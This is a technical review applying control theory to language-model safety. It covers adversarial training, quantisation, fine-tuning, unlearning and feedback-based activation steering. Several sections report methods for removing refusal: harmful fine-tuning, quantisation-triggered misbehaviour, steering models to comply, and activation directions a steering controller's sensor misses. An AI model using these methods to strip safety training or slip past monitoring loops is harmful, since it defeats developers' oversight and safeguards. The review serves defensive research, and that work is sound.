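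### Errors in the controller's own coefficients

Doyle's example concerns an error in the plant. In 1997 Keel and Bhattacharyya argued that robust control methods allow for such errors but usually assume that engineers will implement the controller exactly, even though a computer rounds its coefficients. They took published controllers, including H-infinity designs, and looked for the smallest change in the coefficients that would make each loop unstable. For a magnetic suspension system, the change was only $1.5\times10^{-13}$ percent of the size of the coefficient vector.

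*Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) showed that this figure is misleading. The controller's coefficients range from about 1,500 to nearly $10^{18}$. The destabilising change reduced the coefficient of about 1,500 by 80% and hardly altered the others. The change looks tiny only because the largest coefficients dominate the length of the coefficient vector. When Moreira and Basilio allowed the same percentage error in every coefficient, the loop tolerated errors of up to 6.58%. LAT's perturbation budget has the same weakness, as noted earlier.

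Some of the fragility was real. One H-infinity controller was designed only to let the plant's gain rise as far as possible. Its original coefficients contained a numerical error, but even the corrected controller tolerated errors of only 0.14% in its coefficients. The plant's gain could rise by a factor of 3.5, yet a fall of 0.35% made the loop unstable. Moreira and Basilio blame the objective. When they used H-infinity methods to guard against gain changes in both directions, the new controller tolerated coefficient errors of 14.2%. In another example, they raised the tolerance from 4.34% to 7.69% by changing one number in the function that weights errors by frequency.

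The control engineer Pertti Mäkilä had made similar objections in Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*. He argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poor, and that engineers could fix it by changing either the objective or the implementation. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point. Mäkilä concluded that fragility should not be a big problem if designers choose sensible objectives and numerically robust ways of writing the controller. Moreira and Basilio's calculations largely support him. The 1997 examples show that a designer can't assume a controller is robust to errors that the objective omits, but they don't establish that robust controllers are fragile in general.

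Engineers can implement the same controller in many ways, and some are more sensitive to small errors than others. A controller that needs a gain of 1 could store the number 1, or it could compute 1,001 minus 1,000. A 0.1% increase in the stored 1 raises the gain by 0.1%, but the same percentage increase in 1,001 roughly doubles it.

### Changing weights instead of activations

Keel and Bhattacharyya's question applies more closely to language models than Doyle's does, because it concerns changes to the controller. Doyle assumes that the controller is exact and that the plant differs from the model used to design it. In a language model, the trained weights correspond to the controller, and people often change them after safety training. They fine-tune models on new data, prune them by deleting weights, and quantise them by rounding weights to fewer bits so that they fit on smaller computers.

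A change in weights resembles a change in activations for a single prompt. Suppose part of a layer multiplies activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, and someone adds an error $E$ to that matrix. The result is

$$(W+E)h=Wh+Eh,$$

which is what an attacker would get by adding $Eh$ to the output. If a model provably withstands every perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$ at that point, it also withstands any $E$ for which $\|Eh\|\le\epsilon$. Robustness to activation changes can therefore imply some robustness to weight changes.

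The implication is weak for LAT. Training does not prove robustness to every perturbation in the ball, and fine-tuning can change every layer at once. Standard targeted LAT perturbs only the prompt's token positions, while a weight change also affects the positions in the reply. $\|Eh\|$ can also exceed the budget used in training.

A network can also be robust to changes in its activations but fragile to small errors in its weights. For example, suppose a network computes $1{,}001h-1{,}000h$ along two paths, where $h$ is an activation. Halving the output takes a 50% change in $h$, but only a 0.05% error in the weight 1,001. An attacker who perturbs only $h$ would never find this weakness, while one who could perturb each path separately would find it easily. How well LAT protects against weight errors may therefore depend on which layers and components it attacks.

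Weight changes are more restricted than LAT perturbations in one respect. A LAT attacker computes a new perturbation for each prompt, whereas a single set of changed weights has to produce harmful replies to many prompts. The experiments below show that this restriction does little to protect safety training.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how four chat models with seven or eight billion weights responded to random weight changes. They chose a random direction and moved each layer's weights along it by up to half the length of that layer's weight vector. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

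Small changes left refusal intact, but changes beyond a certain size made it collapse almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a "safety basin". General ability instead declined gradually as the changes grew. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes that safety can disappear suddenly while ability is still falling slowly, so an ability test may give no warning.

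The basin might suggest a comfortable margin, but fine-tuning leaves it easily. These are the success rates for 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 10 harmful examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, the rate stayed at 0.2%, so the direction in which fine-tuning changed the model mattered more than whether it was fine-tuned. They also propose scoring a model by the average safety of randomly changed copies of it. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna and stayed slightly safer under fine-tuning, but two models are too few to establish that the score predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

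Random tests are even less informative for weights than for activations. If refusal depended on one direction in the space of Llama 2 7B's almost seven billion weights, a random change would typically have to be about 80,000 times as large as the most efficient one to have the same effect. The same calculation for activations gave a factor of 64.

*AsFT* (2025) found evidence of such uneven tolerance in Llama 2 7B. The researchers subtracted the weights of an unaligned version from those of the aligned one and treated the difference as an alignment direction. The model stayed safe under large changes in this direction but tolerated much less movement in a harmful direction at right angles to it, which in control terms is structured uncertainty. The researchers therefore describe the basin as narrow.

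Peng and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna often failed after a small random change to the models' weights. However, the Llama 2 test began with only four working prompts. Random changes would make a weak defence because an attacker could search for prompts that work on several altered copies of a model.

### Quantisation and the direction of the error

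Quantisation is not meant to cause harm, but it slightly changes almost every weight. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists it alongside parameter noise, activation noise and hardware faults as ordinary changes that can weaken safety. Findings from audits differ on how often this happens. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether the size of the rounding error or its pattern explains the changes in refusal.

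Kaya compared three chat models of three to four billion weights with copies whose weights were each rounded to one of 16 values. Given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the rounded Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Human labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. But rounding reduced Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

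The Llama model's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so the model had not become better at recognising harm. Rounding seems instead to have shifted the boundary between refusing and answering, as in the earlier threshold example.

Kaya then altered the original weights by errors of the same size but with different patterns:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
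|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The figures are changes in harmful or compliant replies. Neither reversed error had a statistically significant effect alone, but both had clearly different results from the real error. When Kaya varied the real error from fully reversed to twice its size, compliance changed almost in proportion. An engineer who had tested only random errors would have concluded that errors of this size had little average effect on refusal.

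The near-straight line also suggests that training had not minimised harmful compliance with respect to these changes in the weights. At a smooth minimum, small changes in opposite directions would both increase compliance, but in Kaya's results one direction appears to increase it while the other reduces it. The weakness therefore differs from the one in Doyle's example, where the controller is optimal for the assumed plant.

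A test of general performance could miss the change. Applying half the rounding error left Llama's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged but reduced its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. Measuring activations wasn't reliable either, because the real errors moved them along each model's refusal direction as expected, but they also moved that way in some versions whose behaviour stayed the same. Eight-bit copies showed no significant shift after correction for multiple tests, and Q4_K_M, a common four-bit format, shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama.

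If the direction matters, a developer can also choose a helpful one. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts the quantisation of a fine-tuned model to restore the separation between harmful and harmless requests in its activations. It recovered the safety of a seven-billion-weight model in under 40 minutes on one consumer GPU. An attacker can do the reverse. Kaya cites work in which researchers built models that behaved well at full precision but badly once quantised.

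### Why harmless fine-tuning can remove safety

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reviews several studies that found this and describes one defence, SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA compares each fine-tuning update with the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, which AsFT also uses. If the two are too dissimilar, SafeLoRA projects the update onto the subspace the difference defines.

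Pruning experiments also show this weakness. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes work that found small sets of weights whose removal weakens alignment. Researchers found that freezing those weights during fine-tuning was not enough to protect the model. Other weights can change how the frozen ones affect the output, much as one correct coefficient in a controller is little help if another is wrong.

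*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Harmless fine-tuning may start at right angles to the weight directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path toward them. If the bending acts like a steady acceleration, the distance moved along those directions grows with the square of training time. Near its minimum, the alignment loss rises with the square of that distance, and so with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would then multiply the increase in alignment loss by 16.

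This law depends on assumptions about curvature, so it can't predict when a particular chatbot will fail, but it explains why checking the first update can be misleading. Damage that is one unit after 100 steps would be 16 units after 200 and 256 after 400. The paper argues that defences which only keep the initial updates away from sensitive directions miss later movement into them.

### Does LAT slow relearning?

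Unlearning gives a stricter test of weight robustness than refusal, because an attacker tries to restore knowledge that the developer has suppressed. Sheshadri and colleagues' relearning experiment, described earlier, is the main evidence that LAT helps. On average, brief retraining closed a smaller share of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning used LAT.

The scores behind these averages make the benefit less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cyber security, where guessing gives about 0.25. For two of the comparisons, the change was:

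| Method and test | After unlearning | After retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 0.374 | 0.630 | 0.256 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 0.269 | 0.554 | 0.285 |
| RMU, cyber security | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.066 |
| RMU with LAT, cyber security | 0.244 | 0.310 | 0.066 |

The models with LAT still had lower scores after retraining, which is what matters for safety, but they regained at least as many points as the others. They closed a smaller share of the gap because LAT had lowered their scores further before retraining. In these cases, LAT made the initial unlearning more thorough without making the model learn more slowly. Scores near chance are also hard to interpret, because a model can lose more knowledge without its score falling further.

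### Removing knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to those threats. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and had no apparent effect on the models' unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

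They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains adapters to send the activations for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one, while preserving those for harmless text. In another version they added LAT, in which attackers at six layers took four steps for each training step.

The two versions of circuit breaking performed about equally well overall, although LAT made the model more resistant to some text-based attacks. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid both versions, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats.

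The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing methods applied after pretraining could withstand. They say others have consistently undone such methods within several hundred steps or fewer. Che and colleagues' comparison also showed no benefit from LAT.

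Attacks on activations gave a different ranking. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking with LAT resisted them better than filtering did, but filtering did better when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. LAT therefore seems to help most against the kind of perturbation it trains on, as one would expect from a controller designed for a particular uncertainty set.

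Filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers included a passage containing it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, with or without LAT, made this harder, and combining it with filtering improved resistance to several attacks. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that supplied the information.

These experiments concern factual knowledge, which a filtered model would have to learn from scratch. Refusal is different because a model that has learned to follow instructions already has most of what it needs to follow harmful ones, so developers can't remove that ability just by filtering out a subject. This may be why ten examples are enough to undo refusal while millions of tokens fail to restore filtered knowledge.

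### Training against weight changes

Moreira and Basilio consider the 1997 paper's main contribution to be the research it started on non-fragile control, in which designers optimise a controller while allowing for errors in its coefficients. The equivalent for a language model is to let the attacker change the weights during training.

A method called TAR does this by simulating fine-tuning attacks and training the model to withstand them. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as similar to circuit breaking with LAT, except for what the attacker can change. They left TAR out of their comparison because it is delicate and needs a lot of compute, and because in earlier tests it had struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable. A developer can therefore add weight changes to the training objective, but still has to choose which changes to include and find the damaging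 ones. Each simulated attack is also a training run, so the inner problem takes much more compute than LAT's search for a single vector.

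## Would correction while the model runs work better than training alone?

Correcting a model's activations while it runs would probably work best as an addition to training, but nobody appears to have compared it with latent adversarial training (LAT). The nearest evidence comes from small language models facing attacks that swap words. A feedback loop that corrected activations raised accuracy under attack by nearly 10% on average for models with ordinary training, and by about 5% for adversarially trained ones. To keep a model refusing harmful requests, a loop would also need an internal measurement that separates them from harmless ones even when an attacker tries to distort it, and nobody has demonstrated a loop that has one.

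### Fixed weights and feedback

Control systems get much of their robustness from measuring errors and correcting them. A car with its throttle fixed for a flat road slows down on hills, while cruise control restores the speed. Engineers call the fixed throttle open-loop control. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) apply the term to both ordinary and adversarial training, because both produce weights that don't change with the input. LAT is also open-loop in this sense. Its training uses feedback, since each update depends on a measured loss, but the finished model has no added sensor and no separate rule for correcting its activations.

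Error is easy to measure during training, when the developer knows the right answer to each prompt, but nobody supplies that answer at run time. Chen, Li and Zhang therefore used how unusual the activations were as their measure of error. They recorded an image classifier's activations on clean images and found the main directions in which they varied at each layer. For a new image, they treated any part of the activations outside those directions as error. Their controller adds a correction at each layer, chosen by gradient descent to reduce this error without making the corrections too large.

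For a simplified network whose layers are linear and preserve lengths, they prove that the squared deviation from the clean activations after $t$ layers is

$$\alpha^{2t}\|z^\perp\|^2+\|z^\parallel\|^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{1+c},$$

where $c$ is the penalty on corrections, $z^\perp$ is the part of the perturbation outside the usual directions, and $z^\parallel$ is the part inside them. With $c=1$, each layer halves the outside part. A perturbation with 3 units outside and 4 inside therefore shrinks from length 5 toward length 4, but no further. An attacker who keeps the whole perturbation inside the usual directions avoids correction entirely.

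On CIFAR-10 images, the loop raised a standard network's accuracy under a weak gradient attack from 0% to 50%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 88%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) points out that this attack did not use any knowledge of the defence. The same test on a newly trained network gave 34.5%. Both figures measure how well the loop counters attacks designed for a network without it, so an attacker who accounts for the loop could reduce accuracy further.

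Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, in *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*. They replaced the gradient search with a formula that adds little computation. The largest model, OPT-1.3B, was 16.6% accurate under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms. The loop raised this to 44.7% but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 91.2% to 88.7%. The averages of 10% and 5% above come from these experiments, which tested classification and not refusal.

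### Ordinary steering as proportional control

The vector added in activation steering is usually the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmless and harmful ones. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats each layer as a time step and this difference, $r_k$, as the error at layer $k$. Adding a multiple of $r_k$ is then proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error.

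A proportional controller stops pushing when the error reaches zero, so a steady disturbance leaves an offset. In a one-number version of their equations, the error follows

$$e_{k+1}=a(e_k-u_k)+w,$$

where $a$ is the layer's amplification, $u_k$ the correction and $w$ a disturbance. Let $a=1$, $w=0.1$ and $u_k=0.5e_k$. The error settles at 0.2, where the correction of 0.1 exactly balances the disturbance. A stronger correction would shrink this offset but could make the error swing back and forth.

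Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in industry, adds two terms:

$$u_k=K_pr_k+K_iS_k+K_dD_k,\qquad S_k=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{k-1},\qquad D_k=r_k-r_{k-1}.$$

The integral term adds up past errors, so it can keep correcting after the current error has vanished. In the example, with $K_i=0.1$ and a starting error of 1, the error passes zero at the fourth layer, reaches −0.16 at the seventh, and then returns toward zero. The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change, so it reduces the correction when the error is falling quickly. In Qwen2.5-3B and an untrained 150-layer model, Nguyen and colleagues found, as expected, that proportional control left an offset, the integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller. They also prove that the integral term cancels only disturbances that a correction can reach through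 the next layer.

On 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, PID Steering reduced Llama 3 8B's toxic replies from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for a similar method without the integral and derivative terms. The two results varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between runs, so the difference is uncertain. PID Steering was also used to make models stop refusing harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate was 94.9%, against 93.3% for ordinary steering, a difference of fewer than two requests in a test set of about 100.

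PID Steering uses less feedback than its name suggests. Nguyen and colleagues compute the errors from average activations on training prompts and then keep the steering vectors constant. In the additive version, the model gets the same correction whether a new prompt's activations are close to the target or far from it. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore describes the method as effectively open-loop.

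### A controller built on local linearity

Skifstad, Yang and Chou's own method, A-LQR, measures the activations of the current prompt. The first three steps happen once, before the model goes into use:

1. Average the activations $z_k$ at each layer over desirable prompts, and use these averages as a reference path. At each point on the path, compute the layer's Jacobian $A_k$, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each activation on each output. For Llama 3 8B this matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Near the path, a deviation $\delta z_k$ then follows $\delta z_{k+1}\approx A_k\delta z_k+u_k$.
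2. Find the direction $v_k$, of length 1, that points from the average for undesirable prompts to the average for desirable ones, and the distance $\mu_k$ between these averages. The set-point, or target value, for the activation along $v_k$ is $\beta_k^*=\lambda\mu_k$, where the developer chooses $\lambda$.
3. Use the linear quadratic regulator to compute a gain matrix $K_k$ for each layer. This method minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. It works backwards from the last layer, so each correction allows for what later layers will do to it. If the next layer doubles a change, a smaller push is enough.
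4. For each new token, measure the activation along $v_k$ at every layer and add

$$u_k=(\beta_k^*-v_k^\top z_k)\,K_kv_k.$$

Using the same gains for every prompt requires the Jacobians to be similar across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was only about 0.5 even for prompts on one topic.

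They also bound how far the activations can drift from the reference path:

$$\|\delta z_k\|\le G_{k,1}\|\delta z_1\|+\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}G_{k,i+1}\,b_i,\qquad b_i=\tfrac12L_i\|\delta z_i\|^2+\|\varepsilon_i\|.$$

$G_{k,j}$ is the largest factor by which the corrected layers from $j$ to $k-1$, with matrices $A-K$, can stretch a deviation, and $b_i$ is an upper bound on the new error that enters at layer $i$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ arises because the averages do not form a path the model would follow by itself, and $L_i$ measures how far the layer departs from linearity. Suppose $b_i$ is at most 0.1 and the starting deviation is zero. The bound then stays below 0.5 at any depth if each corrected layer shrinks deviations to 0.8 of their size, but it reaches about 142 by layer 32 if each layer enlarges them by a factor of 1.2.

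In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the measured error stayed below the bound. But Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_i$ from the largest values in sampled runs, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold for every prompt. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation, while the steering rule in step 4 responds only to the part along $v_k$.

The table gives the percentage of toxic replies in their experiments. PID-AcT is Nguyen and colleagues' method, and S-PID is a PID controller that measures the current activations against A-LQR's set-point:

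| Model | Original | PID-AcT | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64 | Not tested | 2.32 | 1.12 |

Measuring the current activations made little difference on the first two models but a large difference on Qwen2.5-14B, though PID-AcT and S-PID also use different targets. A-LQR did best on all four models. The 70-billion-weight model is far larger than any in the published LAT experiments.

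These gains sometimes came with worse ordinary performance. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B toward truthful answers, its combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 55.3 to 84.7, but its MMLU score fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. On Llama 3 8B, the combined score rose from 46.2 to 63.6 with no loss on MMLU.

None of the four papers that propose these loops compares its method with LAT. Skifstad and colleagues tested how well their controller, A-LQR, followed the reference path under jailbreak prompts. The bound on its tracking error loosened, but the actual error remained stable. They did not test whether A-LQR could keep a model refusing under those prompts. Their refusal experiments, like Nguyen and colleagues', steered models toward compliance.

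A-LQR also chooses its gains differently from robust control. Skifstad and colleagues treat the error in their linear approximation as a disturbance, but they compute the gains as if there were no disturbance. An H-infinity version would choose the gains against the worst disturbance at some attenuation level $\gamma$. These gains might work better in an adversarial setting, but neither steering paper tests them.

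### When the measurement is wrong

A feedback loop can reach its target without producing the intended behavior. When A-LQR steered Gemma-2-9B away from refusing, refusals fell from 100% to zero, but only 14% of the replies contained the harmful content requested. The rest neither refused nor addressed the request. Steering every token position instead of only the last one raised the share with harmful content to 77%. Similarly, a loop meant to protect refusal could keep the activations at the value associated with refusal while the model gives harmful instructions.

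Feedback also reproduces errors in its sensor. If a speedometer reads 5 km/h too low, cruise control will hold the car 5 km/h too fast. An integral term does not help, because it brings the measured speed to the target, not the actual speed.

An attacker could exploit activation changes that A-LQR doesn't measure. At each layer, the correction depends only on the activation along $v_k$. Llama 3 8B has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to $v_k$, and a change along any of them leaves that layer's correction the same. A later layer may turn the change into one that the controller can measure, but this isn't guaranteed.

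Refusal is harder to control than toxicity because it needs two set-points. A developer can aim for low toxicity on every prompt, but whether the model should refuse depends on the request. The loop must classify the request before choosing a target, and if a jailbreak fools the classifier, the loop will choose the wrong target. LAT requires the model to learn the same distinction, but the developer can label the examples during training.

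### Running costs and removal

LAT adds no computation after training, whereas a feedback loop runs for every token. A-LQR slowed Llama 3 8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and its gain matrices took up 2.0 GB of memory on top of the model's 9.6 GB. Computing the Jacobians takes even more memory, but a developer does this only once.

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the loop. Undoing LAT requires changing the weights, though fine-tuning may do this quickly. A loop is therefore most useful when the developer hosts the model. The developer can then also change $\lambda$ or replace a faulty sensor without retraining.

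### Alignment as a feedback problem

Beren Millidge's *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025) applies the argument for feedback to a much slower process, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Millidge compares relying on perfect initial values with trying to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Small disturbances would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometres, so real spacecraft measure their course and correct it.

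Millidge proposes that developers pause a system between rounds of self-improvement, use behavioral tests and interpretability tools to measure its alignment, and correct any drift with methods such as fine-tuning or steering. The first version would only need to be roughly aligned, and the controller could be much simpler than the system it governs, as a thermostat is simpler than the flow of heat through a house. Millidge acknowledges that the plan depends on good sensors, reliable means of correction, a defined target and short delays.

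Readers of the post questioned whether any of this is available. One objected that researchers have only a vague idea of the set-point and no reliable way to measure a model's distance from it. With such a measurement, the reader argued, developers could change the weights by gradient descent and would not need control theory. Others replied that nobody knows the dynamics of self-improvement, which makes control theory "a framework at best", and that small changes might cause sudden jumps in the properties that matter. One reader also worried that an early system may already have bad goals but be too weak to act on them, so tests of its behavior would find no error to correct.

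The objection about sensors is stronger than the one about gradient descent. Feedback is useful because gradient descent before release could not respond to disturbances that arrive afterwards, even with a perfect measure of alignment. But a controller that corrects toward a bad measure can make a model look safer without making it safer. LAT's loss has a similar weakness, because it measures the probability of particular written replies.

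### Putting a loop around a LAT model

A developer could use LAT first and then add a correction loop, but Chen, Li and Zhang's results suggest that the benefits would partly overlap. On an adversarially trained network, their loop raised accuracy from 40% to 46% under a strong gradient attack, but lowered it from 74% to 73% under a weak one and from 83% to 80% on clean images. Chen and colleagues' self-healing loop also helped adversarially trained language models about half as much as ordinary ones. One of the training methods in that comparison, FreeLB, is closely related to LAT because it perturbs token embeddings.

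LAT might make a model easier to control. If it reduces how much the layers amplify perturbations, the activations will stay closer to the reference path, where the linear approximation is more accurate. In Llama 2 7B, as noted earlier, LAT also concentrated more of the difference between harmful and harmless instructions in two directions, so a controller that measured both would capture more of that difference. Skifstad and colleagues have already steered two concepts at once, though they used football and church rather than harmfulness.

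The developer could also run the loop during LAT:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta^K(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $g_\theta^K$ is the later part of the model with the loop running. The attacker's gradients would pass through the controller, so the search could find perturbations that the sensor misses, and the model would learn to withstand them. Because training changes the weights, the developer would have to recompute the directions, Jacobians and gains from time to time.

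No one appears to have tried this. A useful experiment would compare the original model, LAT alone, a correction loop alone, and both together. Attackers should optimise against the loop, and all four versions should refuse harmless requests at the same rate. The experiment should also test the combined model with the loop switched off, since a model trained with constant correction might learn to depend on it.
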